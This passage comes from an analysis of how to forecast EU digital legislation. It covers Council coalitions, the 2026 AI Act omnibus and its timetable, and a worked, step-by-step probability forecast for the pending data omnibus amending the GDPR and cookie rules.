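Some of that groundwork existed in *A step back to look ahead* (Perarnaud, 2021). It used a dataset of governments' positions in controversial negotiations over data flows and internet platforms between 2016 and 2019, and of how much each issue mattered to them, to map the main divisions and coalitions in the Council. The article came out in June 2021, two months after the AI proposal, and Perarnaud presented it as a guide to the next round of digital legislation. According to the Brussels School of Governance, Perarnaud's doctoral research looked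 at how coalitions and negotiators' skills and resources help governments get what they want in negotiations over digital legislation.

A map of which governments usually side with each other on data rules gives a forecaster a starting point. If two governments usually agree and only one has spoken about AI, the other will probably say something similar. That is a better guess for a silent government than a point halfway between existing law and the Commission's position.

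Earlier disputes over data flows and platforms mostly divided governments over how far to regulate a market, whereas the hardest parts of the AI Act concerned police powers. Governments that disagree about rules for business may both want light rules for their own police and border guards. Past coalitions should therefore be more useful for forecasting disputes over fines and start dates than those over biometric identification.

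More direct evidence appeared within months. By 18 November 2021, 17 governments had submitted written comments on the first 29 articles, including those on the bans and on the classification of systems, the starting point for the high-risk filter. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) lists France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands among them. Germany isn't listed, possibly because it had held an election in September and didn't have a new government until December. A compromise forecast made then would have lacked the position of the largest member state.

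A unanimous general approach shows what all governments can accept, but not which of them gave up the most to reach it or which would be the first to resist a concession to Parliament. In November 2023 the presidency sent governments written questionnaires asking for their views. The answers would have been close to ideal data for a bargaining model, but outsiders saw only what leaked.

Early interviews wouldn't have helped much in predicting the rules on general-purpose AI. French officials in 2021 could hardly have had a firm view on rules for foundation models, because nobody had proposed any. Mistral AI, a French developer of such models, was founded in April 2023, after the Council had adopted its mandate. A dataset that ends in 2019 also could not reflect a French interest that arose in 2023.

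When the joint paper came out, France, Germany and Italy were one government short of a blocking minority. Their share of the EU's population, about 47%, was already more than the voting rule required. In the last week of November 2023, it was therefore most useful for a forecaster to find out whether a fourth government would join them.

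## What do the AI and data law changes proposed in 2025 show?

The changes proposed in 2025 show how much a deadline can speed up negotiations. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two "omnibus" proposals, each of which would amend several laws. The AI omnibus had to pass before an important part of the AI Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and it became law in under eight months. The data omnibus would change the GDPR, the cookie rules and the conditions for training AI on personal data. It had no such deadline, and a year later Parliament still had no negotiating mandate on it.

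| Stage | AI Act | AI omnibus | Data omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to both mandates | 26 months | 4 months | Over 12 months so far |
| Both mandates to provisional agreement | 6 months | 6 weeks | Not started |
| Provisional agreement to signature | 6 months | 2 months | Not started |

### What the AI omnibus changed

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Many of the technical standards that companies would rely on to comply were not ready. The Commission therefore proposed delaying the rules until it had confirmed that the standards were available, with latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

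Parliament's draft report removed the condition and made the two dates fixed, according to the European Outdoor Group. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Both mandates contained the same fixed dates, so the question that mattered most to companies was settled before trilogues began. Taking the midpoint of the two positions therefore forecasts the dates exactly, without a theory of bargaining.

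Two law firm summaries, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), describe what happened to the other main points.

| Issue | AI Act before the change | Commission, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
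| High-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | Six months later | Four months later, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | No duty on companies, only official encouragement | Companies must take measures to support it |
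| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | AI Act applies directly | Requirements come through the machinery law |
| "Nudifier" apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the law's adoption, describes the watermarking change as a cut from six months to three. However, 2 August to 2 December is four months, which is also NautaDutilh's count. Asking forecasters about a calendar date would avoid the argument that a question about "a three-month delay" could have caused.

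The Commission's text can be scored as a forecast of the final law on the three subjects it covered, where 0 means the law kept the AI Act as it stood and 100 means it matched the Commission's proposal. The dates for high-risk systems score 100 if only the latest possible start is counted. Watermarking scores 67 because companies got four of the six months the Commission proposed. AI literacy scores perhaps 50 because the duty survived in a weaker form.

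Average error of the Commission's text = (0 + 33 + 50) / 3 = 28 points.

Three issues are far too few to rank forecasting methods, and the score on the first issue depends on what the forecaster wanted to know. A company planning its budget would still call the forecast on that issue good. But the Commission wanted the start date to depend on the standards, and anyone who predicted that this mechanism would become law would have been wrong, because it was dropped.

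The remaining two rows are a bigger problem for any forecast made in November 2025, because neither was in the proposal. The Commission planned to amend the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation. The title of the enacted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also lists the machinery regulation.

The ban on nudifier apps has a clearer origin. Around the turn of the year, users of the chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X. By the end of March both mandates contained a ban, which made its adoption very likely. The ban covers images, video and audio, as well as AI-generated material showing child sexual abuse. NautaDutilh notes that it applies to apps designed to produce such material, and also to any other system that lacks adequate safeguards and that users could foreseeably use to produce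 it without significant technical changes. A forecaster who asked only whether there would be a ban would have missed this breadth, which matters to every company that offers an image generator.

### The April breakdown and the August deadline

A trilogue in April ended without a deal. The main obstacle appears to have been how far the AI Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, such as machines, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers complained that they had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. But removing all these products from the Act's direct scope would have left much of its high-risk regime to later legislation.

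The eventual solution treats machinery differently from the other products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the law moves machinery to another list in the AI Act's first annex, where products follow a sector-by-sector approach. In return, the Commission can write AI requirements into the machinery rules. Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft stay under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit how the Act applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements. On a scale from 0 (every product stays under the AI Act) to 100 (all are removed), the outcome is somewhere in between, but averaging the positions would not have shown that machinery would be the sector exempted.

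Negotiators reached the provisional agreement in the early hours of 7 May, about six weeks after Parliament adopted its mandate. The governments' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament's two committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports.

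Support was weaker in the plenary vote on 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the result as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. More than a quarter of those voting abstained, twice the share in the committees. The language model that almost never predicted abstentions in the 2024 votes would probably have predicted the result correctly but got many of the abstaining members' votes wrong.

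The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the publication as coming "at the very last minute".

The formal steps from the deal to entry into force took 81 days. If those steps could go no faster, the negotiators needed a deal at least 81 days before 2 August.

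2 August − 81 days = 13 May.

The deal came six days before that. The negotiators' real deadline was therefore in mid-May, and a forecaster who saw the talks fail in April might have thought the negotiators had three months left when they had closer to two weeks. The institutions could have saved some time, such as by publishing the law sooner after the signature, so 13 May was not an absolute limit. Still, a forecaster can easily count back from a legal deadline in advance to work out which weeks to watch.

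Parliament and the Council both wanted the high-risk rules to start later than 2 August, so failure would have hurt both sides. The April breakdown was therefore weaker evidence of trouble than it looked. Each side could hold out on products for another week or two but had nothing to gain from reaching 2 August without a deal.

In November 2025, forecasters could have compared the AI omnibus with a directive the EU had passed earlier that year, which only postponed sustainability duties for companies and took about seven weeks. That was a better comparison than the usual 24 months for a non-urgent file, which would have been a poor guide. Suppose one forecaster relied on the 24-month average and gave the omnibus a 10% chance of being law by 2 August, while another took the deadline into account and gave it 75%.

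Brier score with 10% = (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

Brier score with 75% = (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06.

The comparison between the two omnibuses overstates the effect of a deadline alone. Legislators separated the AI file from the data file to move faster on it, and the AI file's main purpose was a delay that both institutions wanted. The data file would probably have taken longer even with a deadline, because it reopens arguments about privacy that took more than four years to settle in the GDPR.

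### Where the data omnibus stands

Besides changing privacy law, the Commission's data proposal would merge several laws on data sharing into the Data Act, repeal a regulation on online platforms' dealings with businesses, and create a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, lists these changes and notes that Parliament made its industry and civil liberties committees jointly responsible for the proposal.

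The Council announced its mandate on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describe how the mandate differs from the proposal.

| Issue | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for a company that cannot itself identify the person | Existing definition stays, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
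| Training AI on personal data | Allowed where the company has a "legitimate interest", under conditions | Allowed on the same basis, with safeguards and a right to object |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice that users save in their browser | No such duty, but more cookies need no consent, and sites may not ask again for four months |
| Incident reports | One EU portal | National portals |

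Pseudonymised data are records in which a code replaces the name. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to an AI developer and keeps the key. Under the Commission's text, the records could fall outside the GDPR once they reached the developer, because the developer could not tell who the patients were. The Council's text would keep the current definition of personal data, and the EU's data protection authorities would advise on how to apply it.

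The governments' position on the new definition shifted. White reports that they opposed it from February, but NautaDutilh describes a June Council text that kept the Commission's change and added a safeguard for data passed to someone who might re-identify the person. The October mandate left the existing definition unchanged. A forecaster who treated the June draft as final would have placed the Council much too close to the Commission.

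Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl. Together they have about 21% of the EU's population, well short of a blocking minority. But France, with about 15%, had joined Germany in opposing the Commission's plan for browser settings. If France voted with those three against a final deal, the four governments would represent about 36% of the population, just enough to block it.

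Parliament's position is harder to place because it has not adopted one. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft report seen by journalists in June would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the proposed easing of the GDPR. *Preserve privacy safeguards in Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers say* (Tar, 2026) reports that the internal market committee, which only gives an opinion on this proposal, was considering amendments in the same direction.

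Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies. The Austrian privacy group noyb graded each one by whether it would increase or reduce privacy, and published the results on its GDPR-OMNIBUS website. The *Data Privacy Ranking* gives the Greens +17 and the S&D and the Left +12 each. Renew and the Sovereigns score zero, the ECR and the Patriots score below zero, and the EPP has the lowest score.

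noyb campaigns against the proposal, and its grades reflect its own view of what protects privacy. They also count a minor amendment as much as a major one. The order of the groups is believable all the same, and it gives a forecaster something to combine with seat numbers. The three groups with negative scores have 352 seats, nine short of a majority. They would need help from the Sovereigns or Renew, or enough absences on the other side. A majority for a more protective text would need a good part of the EPP.

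The timetable has begun to slip. In October, Rudl expected Parliament's position in February 2027. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that by 23 November the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, was hoping for it in the first quarter of 2027. At the conference where McGrath spoke, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German EPP member Axel Voss, said he expected Parliament's talks to run beyond February. NautaDutilh wrote that the Council wanted to adopt all of the Commission's omnibus laws by the end of 2026, which is no longer realistic for the data omnibus.

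### Writing the questions

The following forecast is dated 5 December 2026. It uses only rough public information, and the inputs marked as judgement could reasonably be different. It shows each step so that a reader who disagrees with a number can change it and see how the forecast changes.

The questions need wording that will still work if the law changes shape. "Will the data omnibus pass?" has no deadline and does not say what happens if the legislators split the file, as they might if they want to save the less controversial parts on data sharing. These versions are safer:

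- Will a law from this procedure that amends the GDPR carry a signature date of 31 December 2027 or earlier? The same question can be asked for 31 December 2028.
- If such a law passes, will it amend Article 4(1) of the GDPR so that data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person?
- If such a law passes, will it require websites to respect a choice about cookies that users have saved in their browser or device?

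The question on personal data specifies the article because the Council wants new rules on pseudonymised data elsewhere in the text. If the question didn't specify it, two people could read the same law and disagree about whether the definition had changed. For the question on cookies, a duty with exceptions, such as one for news websites, would count as a yes.

### From the base rate to a date

About nine in ten proposals eventually pass. If 60% of those pass within two years, which is a judgement, then 54% of all proposals are adopted in that time. That is a fair starting estimate for adoption by the deadline of 31 December 2027, which falls 25 months after the proposal.

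The file's progress is a reason to lower the estimate. If Parliament adopts its mandate at the end of March 2027 and the remaining steps take as long as they did for the AI omnibus, the data omnibus would be signed in mid-July 2027. At the AI Act's pace, it would be signed in late March 2028. A pace close to the AI Act's seems more likely, because the data omnibus has no legal deadline and is much longer than the AI omnibus. On the other hand, the Council's mandate is recent and only three governments opposed it.

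Every percentage in the next table is a judgement.

| When Parliament adopts its mandate | Chance of this | Chance of signature by end of 2027 | Chance of signature by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2027 | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| April to July 2027 | 35% | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 20% | 0% | 45% |

Signed by the end of 2027: 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0 = 30%.

Signed by the end of 2028: 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 79%.

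The 45% in the bottom row allows for a long deadlock like the one over the ePrivacy Regulation. Such a deadlock is a greater risk than a withdrawal. The Commission looks unlikely to withdraw the proposal before the end of 2028, since it is one of this Commission's own priorities and Commissions usually withdraw few proposals in the middle of their terms.

### Placing the positions

On both issues, 0 is existing law and 100 is the Commission's proposal. All the other positions are judgements.

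| Issue | Council | Parliament, centrist majority | Parliament, right-wing majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Cookie choices saved in the browser | 25 | 90 | 40 |

The Council gets 20 on the definition instead of 0 because Rudl thinks the governments only appeared to leave it unchanged, while using the rules on pseudonymised data to make AI training easier. On cookies, the four-month rule would spare users some banners, but far fewer than a browser setting would. The centrist figures follow the direction of the draft report. The right-wing figures are based on the assumption that the EPP would keep much of the narrower definition and share the French and German governments' worry about what browser settings would cost European businesses.

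Members who want strong privacy rules oppose the Commission's change to the definition. They have reason to support its change on cookies, because the browser setting was the only part of the proposal that civil society groups welcomed, according to Rudl. A forecaster who scored each political group as "for" or "against" the whole omnibus would get one of the two issues wrong.

The probabilities that the centre (70%) or the right (30%) will form the majority that writes the mandate are also judgements. The centre still wins most votes, and the draft report leans towards its positions. But the EPP has the worst score in noyb's ranking, and S&D and Renew suspended their coalition talks with the EPP in November.

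### Computing the prediction

The research on trilogues suggests placing the outcome 40 to 45% of the way from the Council to Parliament, so the calculation uses 42.5%. For the definition of personal data:

Centrist majority: 20 + 0.425 × (10 − 20) = 16.

Right-wing majority: 20 + 0.425 × (70 − 20) = 41.

Average: 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 41 = about 23.

The same steps for cookies give 53 with a centrist majority, 31 with a right-wing one and 46 on average. The models' usual error is 20 points, which gives a range of 3 to 43 for the definition and 26 to 66 for cookies.

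Those bands are hard to use because the questions have yes-or-no answers. One way to convert them is to choose which scores count as a yes, then estimate how often the outcome should fall in that range. Suppose a score of 60 or more means the clause is in the law, perhaps in a weakened form (judgement). If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25.

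With a right-wing majority, the predicted outcome on the definition is 41, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (19 points) below the threshold. If outcomes are normally distributed around that prediction, 22% of them would fall above the threshold.

| Issue | Chance of a yes, centrist majority | Chance of a yes, right-wing majority | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | 4% | 22% | 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 22% = 9% |
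| Cookie choices saved in the browser | 39% | 12% | 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 12% = 31% |

The bell curve is used only for convenience. Real errors on issues with two options tend to be either very small or very large, and no outcome can fall outside the ends of the scale. The results should therefore be rounded, and the difference between 9% and 12% means little.

### Adjusting for the Council's majority

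The calculation so far has treated the Council as a single actor, but on cookies the possible blocking minority is a reason to lower the estimate. A deal that brought back the browser setting might lose France's support, and with Germany, Austria and Estonia already opposed, that could be enough to block the law. The presidency has to account for this in negotiations, whatever it might be willing to concede itself.

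The Commission's support for browser settings is evidence for the opposite outcome. Three governments voted against the mandate, so the Council may lack the unanimity it would need to remove the settings if the Commission objects. But the Commission usually gives way, so the forecast falls from 31% to 25% (judgement).

On the definition, the Council's rules and existing law both push the outcome in the same direction. If the talks fail, the GDPR stays as it is. The Council is at 20, so it would rather keep existing law than accept anything beyond 40. That limit is slightly below the 41 that the formula predicts for a right-wing majority, which suggests that the formula places the outcome a little too close to the Commission's text in that case. The difference is too small to justify a change, and 9% can be rounded to 10%.

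The forecast as of 5 December 2026 is then as follows.

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Signed by 31 December 2027 | 30% |
| Signed by 31 December 2028 | 80% |
| New definition in Article 4(1), if the law passes | 10% |
| Duty to respect choices saved in the browser, if the law passes | 25% |

A company has to multiply two of these numbers to estimate the chance that a law will be signed by the end of 2028 and will require it to obey browser settings.

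0.80 × 0.25 = 20%.

The same calculation gives 8% for the new definition. An AI developer counting on coded records to fall outside the GDPR should probably plan for the current law. Training on the basis of a legitimate interest is safer to rely on, because the Commission and the Council both support it and only Parliament could still object.

### What would change the forecast

The forecast for the new definition depends more on the Council's position than on the chance of a right-wing majority. Raising that chance from 30% to 50% lifts the forecast only from 9% to 13%. Placing the Council at 40 instead of 20 doubles the forecast to 18%, and noyb, which says that the governments have largely accepted the Commission's loopholes, might well put the Council there. The best use of another hour would therefore be to read the Council's rules on pseudonymised data closely, ideally with a lawyer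 who can say how much they would change in practice.

The next evidence about the signing date will be when Parliament adopts its mandate. If it does so by 31 March 2027, the chance of signature by the end of that year rises from 30% to 50%. Otherwise, the chance is much lower, based on the remaining cases in the table.

Chance after a missed March date = 0.35 × 0.20 / (0.35 + 0.20) = 13%.

The content of the law will depend partly on which majority passes Parliament's mandate. If the mandate passes with the votes of the EPP, S&D and Renew, the forecast for the new definition should fall to about 4%. If it depends on the groups to the right of the EPP, the forecast should rise to about 22%. The forecast for cookies should move in the opposite direction in each case. The committee vote may not settle which majority will pass the mandate, since the plenary can reject the committees' text, as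 it did with the sustainability omnibus.

France holds a presidential election in April 2027, when trilogues might begin. A new president could change the French position on cookies or leave officials without clear instructions for some weeks. If France said publicly that browser settings are unacceptable, it would be justified to cut the 25% estimate to perhaps 10% (judgement). If the Council presidency instead offered the setting with an exemption for news publishers, and France did not object, 50% would be more reasonable.

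Splitting the file would affect the date more than the content. The parts on data sharing could pass quickly while the GDPR amendments took longer, and the press might report that the data omnibus had become law. The question as worded would still be open, because it concerns the law that amends the GDPR.
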